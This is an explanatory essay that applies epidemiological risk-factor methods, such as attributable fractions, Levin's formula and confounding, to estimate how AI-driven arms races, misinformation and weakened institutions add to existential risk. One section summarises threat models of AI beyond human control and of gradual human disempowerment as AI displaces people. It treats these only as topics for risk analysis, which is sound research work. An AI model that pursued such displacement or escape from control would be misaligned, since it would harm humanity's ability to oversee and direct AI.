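# Estimating how much AI-driven social stressors add to existential risk with the methods of epidemiology

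## Risk factors in public health and in the study of existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent collapse of civilization would count, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A plague that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe within a stated period, often a century. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put it at about one in six for the next hundred years. That figure is a considered judgement, since nobody can calculate a frequency for something that has never happened.

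Most research on existential risk focuses on one hazard at a time. A hazard is something that could directly cause an existential catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, an engineered pandemic or AI beyond human control. This approach leaves out what Ord calls existential risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. For example, a war between great powers might not end humanity by itself, but governments fighting one would be more likely to develop and use biological weapons, and less likely to cooperate on other problems. An AI arms race, a public that no longer agrees on basic facts, or a legislature that no longer passes laws could do harm in a similar way. AI may be making several of these risk factors worse. How much existential risk it adds this way is an open question, and epidemiology, the study of what causes disease in populations, has tools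 for questions of the same form.

### Counting ill health twice

Ord took the idea of existential risk factors from public health. He had worked on global health earlier in his career, and he has said that researchers on the global burden of disease inspired him. Those researchers sort the world's ill health by disease and also estimate how much of it would go away if nobody smoked or drank.

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates both burdens for 204 countries and territories. It measures them in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The total is the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with illness or injury, weighted by severity. In 2023 the world total was 2.80 billion DALYs, about 65% of them from early death.

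They then divide up the same 2.80 billion in two ways. One division is by disease or injury, and there each lost year has one place. The other is by risk factor. A risk factor is anything that raises the probability of a bad outcome, whether or not it can produce the outcome alone. The largest entries in each division look like this:

| Disease | Share of all DALYs, 2023 | Risk factor | Share of all DALYs, 2023 |
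|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 6.9% | High blood pressure | 8.4% |
| Disorders of newborns | 6.1% | Fine-particle air pollution | 8.2% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | Smoking | 5.8% |

The 5.8% attributed to smoking is roughly 160 million DALYs. These come from heart attacks, strokes and lung cancers already counted in the disease column, regrouped by what would have prevented them, so they don't add to that column's total.

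The shares for risk factors also overlap, unlike the shares for diseases. Hay and colleagues attribute 28.9% of all DALYs to behaviour (smoking and diet, for instance), 18.1% to metabolic conditions such as high blood pressure, and 16.0% to the environment and the workplace. These add up to 63%, but all 88 risk factors together account for only 45.5%, because a single case of disease can have several preventable causes. If a smoker with high blood pressure has a stroke, either quitting smoking or treating the blood pressure might have prevented it, so the stroke counts towards both.

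Ord made the same observation about existential risk in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He said that the contributions of different risk factors need not add to one, because removing one factor reduces how much risk removing the next can eliminate.

Ord borrowed the question from public health, but existential risk research lacks the data that epidemiologists use to answer it. For each risk factor, Hay and colleagues need to know how much of it people encounter, how strongly it raises the probability of each disease, what level of it would do the least harm, and how much of the disease there is. They had more than 55,000 data sources on exposure and more than 3,800 on the effect of exposure on disease, and they worked through 676 pairings of a risk factor with an outcome. No comparable data exist on how an arms race affects the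 probability of human extinction, and none ever will, because a single extinction would leave no one to record it.

### Ratios and differences

In epidemiology, the exposure is the factor whose effect researchers want to measure, and the outcome is the event they count. In a study of whether smoking causes lung cancer, smoking is the exposure and lung cancer is the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow 1,000 smokers and 1,000 people who have never smoked, and that over thirty years 100 of the smokers and 5 of the others get lung cancer. The probability of lung cancer is then 10% for smokers and 0.5% for the others. The risk ratio is 10% divided by 0.5%, or 20, and the risk difference is 10% minus 0.5%, or 9.5 percentage points.

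The risk ratio and the risk difference can rank effects in opposite orders. Suppose 300 of the same 1,000 smokers and 150 of the 1,000 non-smokers develop heart disease. The risk ratio is only 2, which makes smoking look far less dangerous to the heart than to the lungs. But the risk difference is 15 percentage points, so smoking is associated with 150 extra cases of heart disease, compared with 95 extra lung cancers. The risk difference is larger for heart disease because the disease is common even among non-smokers.

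How much a risk factor adds to existential risk depends heavily on which hazards it worsens, because the hazards differ in size by factors of hundreds. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in 10,000, and the chance for an engineered pandemic at about one in 30. On those figures, doubling the danger from natural pandemics would add 0.01 percentage points to existential risk, while raising the danger from engineered pandemics by a tenth would add about 0.33 points, roughly thirty times as much. Ord concluded that a large risk factor probably has to work through the large hazards. He found it hard to construct a case in which climate change mattered much by worsening natural pandemics, and easier to imagine that political strain from a warming climate might raise the risks from AI and engineered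 pandemics by a tenth or so. He acknowledged that he was only sketching combinations of numbers.

### The world without the exposure

The smoking figures compare two groups of real people, whereas a causal claim compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under different conditions. To say that smoking caused someone's cancer is to say that they would not have got it, or not then, if they had never smoked. Nobody can observe that alternative, so epidemiologists compare groups instead, which is sometimes a poor substitute. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but taking the lighters away would not prevent any cancers, because smoking accounts for both the lighters and the cancer. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding, and much of their work consists of finding ways to deal with it.

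Researchers also have to decide how much exposure to assume in the imagined world. Hay and colleagues compare actual exposure with the level that would do least harm. That level is zero for smoking but above zero for blood pressure, since people need some blood pressure to live.

In Ord's version of the imagined world, someone could press a button to guarantee that no great-power war, hot or cold, would happen for the next hundred years. The resulting fall in existential risk would be the contribution of great-power war, which Ord guessed to be something like a tenth of the total. This approach is useful partly because it puts risk factors and hazards on the same scale. Ord complained that people who worry about humanity's survival tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who tries to ease tension between the United States and China. By his estimate, asteroids pose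 much less than a 1% risk over a century, and great-power war contributes more than that.

*Existential risk factor*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, where many researchers in this field publish, pairs the term with its opposite, the existential security factor, which lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord's example was better education. The choice between the two terms is often only a choice of starting point, since calling war a risk factor gives the same estimate as calling peace a security factor.

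Hazards and risk factors can overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) follows Ord in drawing the usual distinction. A hazard can destroy humanity's potential by itself, while a risk factor may be unable to but makes some hazard more likely or leaves people less able to respond. Ord treats climate change as both. He counts it as a hazard because he could not rule out that extreme warming would cause an existential catastrophe, and he also guessed that it contributes between about 0.1% and 1% to existential risk as a risk factor, perhaps somewhat more than it does directly. A risk factor is therefore better defined by its effect on the probability of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could also cause one alone.

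AI, too, can be both a hazard and a risk factor. AI beyond human control is a hazard, and by Ord's estimate the largest, with a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the century. The AI that chooses what people see on social media may instead be a risk factor, because it may damage the society that has to deal with the hazards. Ord described climate change as "a stressor on national and international relations" because it uses up goodwill and attention that governments could have used to deal with other dangers. The word also suits the social effects of AI, so here a stressor means a social condition that acts as a risk factor for existential catastrophe.

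### Three stressors on one diagram

The computer scientists Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried to diagram the whole set of connections. Their diagram starts with current and near-term AI, meaning systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building. Arrows lead from AI to social and political conditions, and from those to the hazards: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental catastrophe, natural events such as asteroid impacts, a future AI at odds with human aims, and a repressive regime stable enough to last forever. They did not assume that AI would reach human-level general intelligence before it could do this kind of harm. A few arrows go straight from AI to a hazard, for example when someone uses AI to help design a pathogen or when the electricity used to train large models adds to carbon emissions. The rest pass through social and political conditions, most of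 them through three stressors.

The risk factor with the widest reach is the arms race, a competition in which each side's progress pushes the other to go faster. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the growing belief in Washington that America has to beat China in AI, and argue that this belief can do damage whether or not it is well founded. States that think they are in a race have reasons to skimp on safety, which makes an uncontrollable AI more likely. They may also refuse to coordinate with their rivals. If the tension ends in war, they could use nuclear and biological weapons. Even a peaceful race absorbs money and attention. AI's effect on hacking also enters the diagram here, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think it affects existential risk mainly by making states more afraid of one another.

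Epistemic degradation is damage to a society's ability to find out what is true and to agree on it. The systems that rank posts on social media are designed to hold people's attention, so they favour material that makes people angry. Artificial images and recordings can make a false story convincing. They also help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. The diagram has arrows from these problems to pandemics and climate change, two dangers that governments can't contain unless large numbers of people cooperate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, during which false stories about vaccines spread widely online.

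Institutions weaken when governments and public bodies become less able to make decisions and carry them out, or lose the trust they need to do so. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, a polarized public elects representatives who will not compromise, and laws that would address serious dangers fail to pass. Large technology companies may also gain enough lobbying power to hold off regulation. Weakened institutions appear in the diagram as a general factor affecting every hazard, because a government that can't act is a problem whatever the danger. Epistemic degradation causes some of this weakening, so weakened institutions are both a stressor in their own right and a mediator, meaning an intermediate step between another stressor and catastrophe.

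None of these conditions began with AI, and they change for reasons that have little to do with it. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since he wrote his book, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. He also thought the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in global institutions. An estimate of AI's contribution has to separate what AI adds from what would have happened anyway.

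### Arrows without magnitudes

The evidence behind the diagram is strongest at the beginning of each path. The spread of falsehoods about COVID-19 vaccines on social media is well documented. It is a conjecture that similar falsehoods could turn a survivable pandemic into the end of humanity, and a reasonable person could accept the documented claim without giving the conjecture much weight. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their work a position paper and present its central claim as a hypothesis.

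Even so, they drew tentative conclusions about the sizes of the effects from the diagram. Because relations between states bear on five of the six hazards, they suggested that AI's effect on those relations deserves particular attention. They considered its effect on relations between states and their citizens less concerning, because those relations bear only on the hazard of a repressive regime. They rightly called such deductions "speculative at best". An arrow that slightly raises a one-in-30 hazard can add more risk than several that double hazards of one in 10,000. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the hazards are divided. If biological threats were split into natural and engineered pandemics, the arms race would gain an arrow without becoming any more dangerous.

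The diagram shows which paths to examine, and the remaining task is to estimate their magnitudes. Each path needs at least two estimates, one of how much AI changes the stressor and one of how much the stressor changes the probability of catastrophe. As an example with made-up figures, suppose that AI raises the chance of a serious arms race from 40% to 50%, and that existential risk would be 17% with such a race and 15% without one. AI would then raise total risk from 15.8% to 16%, adding 0.2 percentage points through this path. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen left real estimates to future work, which they expected to be "both challenging and speculative". They were writing in 2022, largely about AI that ranks posts and recognizes faces. The same paths may exist for newer kinds of AI, but there is no reason to think that their magnitudes would be the same.

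Ord gave a practical reason for wanting even rough numbers. Almost anything that people already think worthwhile, from schools to diplomacy, can be presented as work on an existential risk factor. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called the idea dangerous for that reason. People might use it to justify what they wanted to do anyway, and effort might shift from neglected hazards to causes that are small, or so broad that one more person makes hardly any difference. A causal diagram does not prevent this, but an estimate of the effect's size might give some protection, provided that the estimate could have come out small.

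The number could also be negative. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI may help people deal with existential risks, and that they did not try to work out the balance. Even within their subject, AI can both raise and lower risk. It helps attackers break into computer networks and helps defenders detect break-ins. The same could hold for pandemics, if AI speeds up the design of vaccines as well as pathogens. An estimate therefore has to establish whether AI increases or decreases existential risk overall, and by how much. A total near zero would not mean that the stressors were harmless. If AI added one percentage point of risk through arms races and removed one through better medicine, governments that prevented the arms races could keep the medicine and lower the risk by one point.

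## Defining the catastrophe, the stressor and the world without it

Suppose someone estimates that existential risk over the next century is 17% with an AI arms race and 15% without one. Two people could accept that estimate but interpret it differently. One might count only human extinction as an existential catastrophe, while the other also counts permanent dictatorship. They might also disagree about whether ordinary commercial competition is an arms race, or about how the race was prevented or ended in the world without one. These choices must be made before calculating the risk, and they can change the result severalfold.

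### Extinction, existential catastrophe or a lesser disaster

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define, but not every extinction would be a catastrophe. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, and that it would be no disaster if our distant descendants evolved into another species. The catastrophe would therefore be the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition excludes permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. Dictatorship is one of the likelier ways for weakened institutions to end in catastrophe, so an estimate confined to extinction would miss much of the effect of social stressors.

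Existential catastrophe covers these cases, but it can be hard to tell whether one has happened. Greaves imagines a dictator who takes over the world with the help of AI and seems certain to keep it. People living shortly afterwards could not know whether they had witnessed an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. The term also combines very different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all real influence over the future. An arms race might double the probability of collapse without changing the probability of disempowerment. A single risk ratio for all three would hide that difference, so it is better to estimate them separately and then combine them, counting a collapse that ends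 in extinction only once.

The other option is to use a lesser catastrophe as a proxy, such as an event that kills a tenth of humanity within a few years. Forecasters can think about such an event more concretely, and it has closer historical precedents. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive. But a stressor's effect on the proxy may be a poor guide to its effect on existential risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 10% without an arms race, and that one in twenty of these catastrophes would be existential. Existential risk from this source is then 0.5%. Now suppose that a race adds ten percentage points, all of it from wars with a one in a hundred chance of being existential. The race doubles the probability of the proxy but raises existential risk only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

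Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason to expect gaps of this kind. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why every such protection would fail. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not explain this. A proxy based on deaths would also miss permanent disempowerment that came about without a sudden disaster. The proxy is still useful as a first step if the estimator also includes the probability that the lesser catastrophe becomes an existential one, and allows that probability to differ between the worlds with and without the stressor.

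### How broadly to define the stressor

The attributable fraction is the share of total risk that would disappear if the stressor were moved to its baseline, meaning its level in the imagined comparison world. Defining the stressor more broadly can make this fraction larger. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) gives an extreme example in which being over fifteen counts as a risk factor for breast cancer. Its attributable fraction could then be 100%, but we would have learned nothing about what causes the disease.

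The same thing can happen with an arms race. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the next century:

| Kind of competition over AI | Futures | Existential catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Military race between states | 20 | 5 |
| Commercial race only | 40 | 7 |
| No race | 40 | 4 |

In an example with 100 equally likely futures, 16 end in catastrophe, so total existential risk is 16%. If only the military race counts as an arms race, 20 futures have a race and 5 of those end in catastrophe, or 25%. Of the 80 futures without a race, 11 end in catastrophe, or 13.75%. Assuming that the race causes the whole difference in risk between the two groups, removing it would lower total risk by 2.25 percentage points. That is 14% of the total, a share called the attributable fraction. If commercial races count too, the risk without a race is 10% and the attributable fraction rises to 38%. But a race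 then looks less dangerous, because the risk in futures that have one falls from 25% to 20%. Treating competition as a matter of degree avoids a sharp line between race and no race, but requires some way to measure competition.

### Which world to compare with

Zero exposure can be the baseline for smoking but not for blood pressure, and even where zero is possible, it is not always the safest level. *Population-level risks of alcohol consumption by amount, geography, age, sex, and year* (Bryazka, Reitsma and colleagues, 2022) estimated that for people aged 40 and over, the safest amount of alcohol ranged from about 0.1 to 1.9 standard drinks a day, depending on the population, because small amounts appeared to protect against heart disease and diabetes. Rivalry between states could be similar, because a world without it might be one in which a single power faced no opposition and could become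 a permanent dictatorship.

Hay and colleagues' figures belong to the Global Burden of Disease study, whose researchers call their least-harm baseline the theoretical minimum risk exposure level. It is theoretical because it need not be a level that anybody could reach. Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, list three alternatives: the plausible, feasible and cost-effective minimums. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* defines a plausible minimum as one that people can imagine, even if it is unlikely soon. A feasible minimum is one that some real population has already achieved, and a cost-effective minimum takes account of what the reduction would cost. For diarrhoeal disease, the researchers chose a plausible minimum, in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water, washes their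 hands with soap when it matters, and lives in a community where more than 75% of people have basic sanitation.

For an AI arms race, a plausible minimum might be competition within limits that each side can verify. That is a more informative comparison than a world without rivalry, but it depends on how much cooperation the estimator can imagine. A feasible minimum is harder to find. *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* used the best level of smoking, drinking or body weight observed in any of the eleven countries for each age and sex. There is only one world, so an estimator who wants an observed level of international rivalry has to take it from an earlier period.

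A past level of competition over AI, such as that of 2015, has the advantage that people remember it and left records of it. But AI was much weaker in 2015. The comparison should return only the race to its 2015 level and leave everything else as it is now, and it is hard to say what today's AI would be like with the rivalry of 2015. Ending a race is also different from never having had one. As the study of eleven countries points out, a policy can turn smokers into former smokers but not into people who never smoked. Two states that stopped racing would still have the AI models they had built, and probably some of the mistrust.

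Forouzanfar and colleagues make a related distinction between attributable and avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the ill health that people would not have today if past exposure had been different, while avoidable burden is the future ill health that a change in exposure could still prevent. Since no existential catastrophe has happened, anyone estimating existential risk in order to reduce it is interested in avoidable burden. A comparison with a world that never had the race is likely to overstate how much anyone can still reduce the risk.

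The choice of baseline can be contentious even with good data. According to *Global burden of ischemic heart disease*, the 2017 round of the Global Burden of Disease study put the safest intake of red meat at 18 to 27 grams a day. The 2019 round put it at zero. *Unacceptable use of substandard metrics in policy decisions* (Stanton, 2024), which criticizes the change, reports that the number of deaths attributed to unprocessed red meat rose 36-fold between the two rounds, to 896,000 a year. The new baseline explains only part of the rise, because the researchers had also revised their estimates of how meat affects disease. They later agreed to abandon the zero and gave a range of 0 to 200 grams a day for the safest intake. Given this much uncertainty about meat, an estimate of the safest level of international rivalry deserves very little confidence. An estimator would do better to describe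 a particular world and use it as the baseline.

### What puts an end to the race

Ord's button would guarantee a century without great-power war, but he did not specify how it would work. Levine objected to the same omission in public health during a dispute about how many American deaths to attribute to obesity. She argued that better data and statistics could not settle what the number meant, because the number of deaths that ending obesity would prevent depends on how people lose the weight. Changes in diet and exercise would affect health very differently from widespread liposuction, and a famine would reduce obesity while killing people in other ways.

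Taken literally, the attributable fraction is the share of risk that would disappear if the risk to exposed people fell immediately and permanently to that of unexposed people, while nothing else changed. Levine argues that the fraction has no clear meaning as a measure of preventable risk unless some intervention could bring about that change. She considers the reply that it might still be an interesting thought experiment, but answers that no evidence could show such an experiment to be wrong, so whoever performs it should explain what it is for. She accepts that researchers will keep calculating the fraction, but wants them to name an intervention and estimate its consequences.

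An AI race between two states could end in several ways. They could sign a treaty that limits the most dangerous work and lets inspectors check. One of them could win so decisively that the other gives up. Or AI progress could halt everywhere. In all three cases the race is over, but the remaining risks differ. The following percentages are invented, and for simplicity no future contains more than one catastrophe:

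| Source of existential risk | Race continues | Treaty | One side wins | AI progress halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human control | 10 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| War and engineered pandemics | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 18 | 9 |

The treaty gives both sides more time to test their systems, and the risk falls by 4 points, or 24% of the total. Someone might still cheat, and the reduction lasts only as long as the treaty does. A victory could also give the winner time to be careful, since nobody is close behind, but it might leave the winner with permanent power. In the table, that danger outweighs the benefit, so the attributable fraction is minus 6%. Halting progress removes 47% of the risk, even though the two states might compete over other weapons and everyone would lose any help AI could have given against pandemics.

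Most of the reduction comes from stopping AI, which would have been somewhat dangerous even without a race, so it would be wrong to attribute 47% of existential risk to the race. The treaty comes closer to isolating the effect of the race, although inspections would change other things as well. None of the three endings meets the condition that nothing else should change.

A forecaster who has to state the risk "if the race ends" is therefore averaging over the possible endings, perhaps without noticing. If the chances are 50% for a treaty, 30% for a victory and 20% for a halt, the average risk is 13.7%. That may be a good forecast, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs the risk after a treaty, which is 13%, and one hoping to win needs the risk after a victory, which is 18%. Levine's argument therefore still allows "the contribution of the AI race" to be estimated, but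 as several numbers, one for each way of ending the race.

### The stressor, AI's part in it and AI's net effect

People may also use the same words for three different comparisons. In the earlier example, AI raises the chance of a serious arms race from 40% to 50%. Total existential risk is 16%, and it would be 15% if no race could happen, so the whole stressor contributes one percentage point. That figure includes risk from rivalry unrelated to AI.

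Estimating how much risk AI adds requires comparing the actual amount of rivalry with the amount that would exist without AI's influence. The standard epidemiological formula, as *Distribution of Major Health Risks* presents it, allows this because the alternative level of exposure doesn't have to be the safest one. In the example, AI adds 0.2 percentage points of risk by making a race more likely. But AI may also make a race more dangerous. If existential risk during a race would have been 16.5% without AI, rather than 17%, total risk without AI's influence would have been 15.6%, and AI's addition would double to 0.4 percentage points.

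AI's net effect also includes the risks that it reduces. If better vaccines and earlier warnings took away 0.5 points, AI's net effect through these channels would be a reduction of 0.1 points. This would still omit the danger of AI beyond human control, which Ord put at one in ten, so anyone making a claim about AI's net effect has to say whether it includes that danger. A diplomat trying to prevent an arms race needs to know the risk from the whole stressor, while someone writing rules on military AI needs to know how much of that risk AI adds. The net effect matters mainly to someone deciding whether the world should have AI at all.

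AI's net effect on existential risk may depend on what other dangers the world faces, much as alcohol's net effect on health depends on which diseases are common in a population. Bryazka and colleagues combined alcohol's effects on 22 health outcomes, weighting each by how much ill health it causes in a given population. The safest amount was between zero and 0.6 drinks a day for people aged 15 to 39, and higher for many older people, who have more heart disease for alcohol to prevent. Similarly, an AI system that speeds up vaccine design might lower existential risk if pandemics are the main danger, but do little to offset its harms if the main danger is war.

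### When the stressor becomes the catastrophe

The definitions so far assume that the stressor and the outcome are separate. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which they may not be. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even dictators a reason to keep people fairly content. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

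This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. Citizens might try to use the government to protect their economic position, but the companies that profited from AI could spend their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever, through investments or a basic income, while having less and less say over what the economy does. In the absolute form, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the relative form would be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose.

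The relative form is at most a stressor if the outcome is extinction, but it is itself the outcome if we are measuring existential catastrophe and the loss is permanent. Other accounts of gradual change put the catastrophe later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In this account, weakened institutions are clearly a stressor.

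An estimate can mislead if it counts one thing as both cause and effect. Epidemiologists sometimes do this deliberately. *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* attributes 100% of diabetes to high blood sugar, because high blood sugar is part of what diabetes means. The figure is true by definition, so it is not a finding about causes. Suppose that institutions slip badly out of human control in 20 of 100 futures. People never regain control in 4 of those futures, and in another 3 the weakened institutions fail to contain a deadly pandemic. If all 7 count as catastrophes, and 8 of the other 80 futures also end in catastrophe, the risk ratio is 35% divided by 10%, or 3.5. If the 4 cases of permanent disempowerment are not counted as catastrophes, the ratio is 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5. Both ratios are legitimate, but only the second describes how weakened institutions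 affect other hazards.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that handing decisions to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only when the loss of human influence is permanent and there is no realistic way to restore it. Until then, people may still be able to take the decisions back. On that definition, a loss of control counts as a stressor unless it is unrecoverable, in which case it is an outcome. Since nobody can be sure at the time whether a loss is recoverable, an analyst could measure the stressor at a fixed date, count only outcomes after that date, and report permanent disempowerment separately.

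That line needs its own estimate of whether people would reverse the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. People who felt they were losing control might organize, strike or vote for restrictions, as people have resisted earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail, so they and Jedlička disagree about how strong it would be. Jedlička's historical analogies make successful resistance conceivable, but they come from periods when governments and employers still needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change.

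### Whether hazards and risk factors really differ

Some critics question the distinction between hazards and risk factors. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a short online discussion, begins by arguing that probability theory treats the two alike. Suppose that 20 of 100 futures contain a great-power war, 10 contain an engineered pandemic, and 4 contain both. A pandemic occurs in 20% of the futures with a war, compared with 10% of all futures, and a war occurs in 40% of the futures with a pandemic, compared with 20% of all futures. Each is twice as likely when the other occurs, so we can't tell from these probabilities which is the hazard and which is the risk factor.

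The order of events also does not settle which event is the risk factor and which is the hazard. A pandemic might kill most of humanity, and a war among the survivors might then end civilization for good. War usually counts as the risk factor and the pandemic as the hazard, but here the war would be the direct cause. Preventing either might prevent the catastrophe.

A commenter in the same discussion accepts the mathematics but argues that the difficulty is causation. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, is equally true read in either direction, but pushing a sofa is what makes it move. The commenter follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in connecting causation with what someone can manipulate, so which things count as risk factors depends on the task. People working on pandemics may treat great-power conflict as an outside condition that makes their problem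 worse, while people trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan may treat bioterrorism the same way.

The critics are right that the labels make no difference to the arithmetic, but the effect of preventing wars depends on the causal direction. Of the 100 futures, 80 have no war, and 6 of those 80 (7.5%) contain a pandemic. If wars lead to pandemics, and nothing else connects the two, preventing every war would reduce the probability of a pandemic from 10% to 7.5%. If pandemics lead to wars instead, preventing the wars would leave it at 10%.

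## Calculating the share of risk due to a stressor

When wars lead to pandemics in the last example, preventing every war removes a quarter of the 10% risk of a pandemic, so the attributable fraction of war is 25%. In general:

attributable fraction = (P(actual) − P(baseline)) / P(actual)

P(actual) is the probability of the outcome in the world as it is, and P(baseline) is its probability in a hypothetical world where the stressor is at its baseline. The share is easy to calculate once both are known, but P(baseline) is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the hypothetical world.

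### Levin's formula

Epidemiologists have long used a shortcut that replaces P(baseline) with two quantities they can often measure. Faustini and Davoli (2020), in *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, trace the idea to work on cancer that Morton Levin published in 1953. (He is not the Levine who objected to the obesity figures.)

Let p be the probability that the stressor occurs, R the risk of the outcome when it does not, and RR the risk ratio. The risk when the stressor does occur is then R × RR. Averaging over both kinds of future gives a total risk of R × (1 + p(RR − 1)). If removing the stressor leaves every future with risk R, the total falls by R × p(RR − 1). Dividing the fall by the total cancels R and leaves Levin's formula:

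attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

In the example, a war occurs in 20% of futures. Pandemics occur in 20% of the futures with a war and 7.5% of those without one, so the risk ratio is 2.67. That makes p(RR − 1) equal to one third. Dividing one third by one and a third gives 25%, as before.

Because R cancels, calculating the fraction doesn't require knowing the absolute level of risk. This is useful for existential risk, whose absolute level is very uncertain. Converting the fraction into percentage points still requires an estimate of that level.

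The fraction depends on how common the stressor is as well as how dangerous it is. With the invented risk ratio of 20 for smoking and lung cancer, smoking accounts for 79% of lung cancers if one adult in five smokes, but only 49% if one in twenty does. The risk ratio can also vary between populations. *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006) explains that a cause looks stronger where the other factors it needs are more common. For example, an arms race in AI that can't yet do much harm would have a low risk ratio, but the same race could have a much higher one ten years later.

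Some authors use "attributable fraction" for a different quantity, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure. It equals (RR − 1)/RR, which is 95% for the smokers. Faustini and Davoli give this formula and warn against treating the figure for exposed people and the figure for a whole population as interchangeable. Multiplying the figure for exposed people by the share of all cases that occur among them gives the figure for the whole population. In the war example, 4 of the 10 pandemics occur in futures with a war and (RR − 1)/RR is 62.5%, so the fraction for all futures is 40% × 62.5% = 25%.

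The attributable fraction also means something different for existential risk than for disease. A health ministry can say that smoking caused about 95 of 120 lung cancers without knowing which 95. Humanity will suffer at most one extinction, so there are no cases to divide up. An attributable fraction of 25% for war means that removing war would cut the probability by a quarter, not that war would be a quarter of the cause of whatever eventually happened.

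### When the formula and the definition disagree

Levin's formula matches the definition only if futures without the stressor show what the other futures would be like with the stressor removed. If pandemics lead to wars instead, the formula has the same inputs and still gives 25%, but the true fraction is zero.

A confounder, like smoking in the example of the cigarette lighters, creates a subtler error. Imagine that relations between states are tense in 50 of 100 futures and calm in the other 50. Tension makes war more likely, and it also raises existential risk in other ways. War multiplies the risk by 1.5 in both groups:

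| | Tense futures | Calm futures |
|---|---|---|
| Number with a war | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Existential risk with a war | 30% | 15% |
| Existential risk without a war | 20% | 10% |

Total existential risk is 18.25%. Preventing every war without reducing the tension would lower it to 15%, so the true attributable fraction is 18%. An analyst who overlooked the tension would compare an average risk of 27.9% in the futures with a war to 13.1% in the others, and would get a risk ratio of 2.1 and an attributable fraction of 28%. This fraction is too high because 45 of the 65 futures without a war are calm, so some of their lower risk is due to the lack of tension rather than the lack of war.

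Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, sets out the remedy in Judea Pearl's notation. Webster distinguishes the risk given that no war happens from the risk given do(no war), where "do" means that someone intervenes to prevent it. The second figure is the average of the risk without war in tense futures and in calm ones, weighted by how common each kind is among all futures. Half of 20% plus half of 10% is 15%, the correct baseline. The method works only if the analyst has identified and measured the confounders. Webster could adjust for education and social position in a study of nearly 500,000 British volunteers, but there is no comparable list of everything that affects both war and human survival.

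With the corrected risk ratio of 1.5, Levin's formula gives 15%, which is too low. The formula doesn't account for war being most common in the tense futures, where it multiplies a risk that is already high. Webster shows that the formula understates the fraction if the stressor tends to occur where other dangers are high, and overstates it if the stressor tends to occur where they are low. The formula matches the definition when the two are unrelated. Multiplying the share of catastrophes that occur in futures with a war (53%) by (RR − 1)/RR (one third) avoids the problem and gives 18%.

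Ord has asked his question about great-power war in both forms. In *The Precipice*, he asked readers how much existential risk would disappear if they *knew* that the great powers would not go to war. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he asked about the button, which would prevent such a war. The button question is better for measuring what war contributes, because someone who learned that there would be no war would also learn that the century was probably a calm one, and might lower their estimate of existential risk for that reason as well.

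### What Ord's tenth implies about war

A tenth of Ord's one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, so on his figures existential risk would fall from 16.7% to 15% without great-power war.

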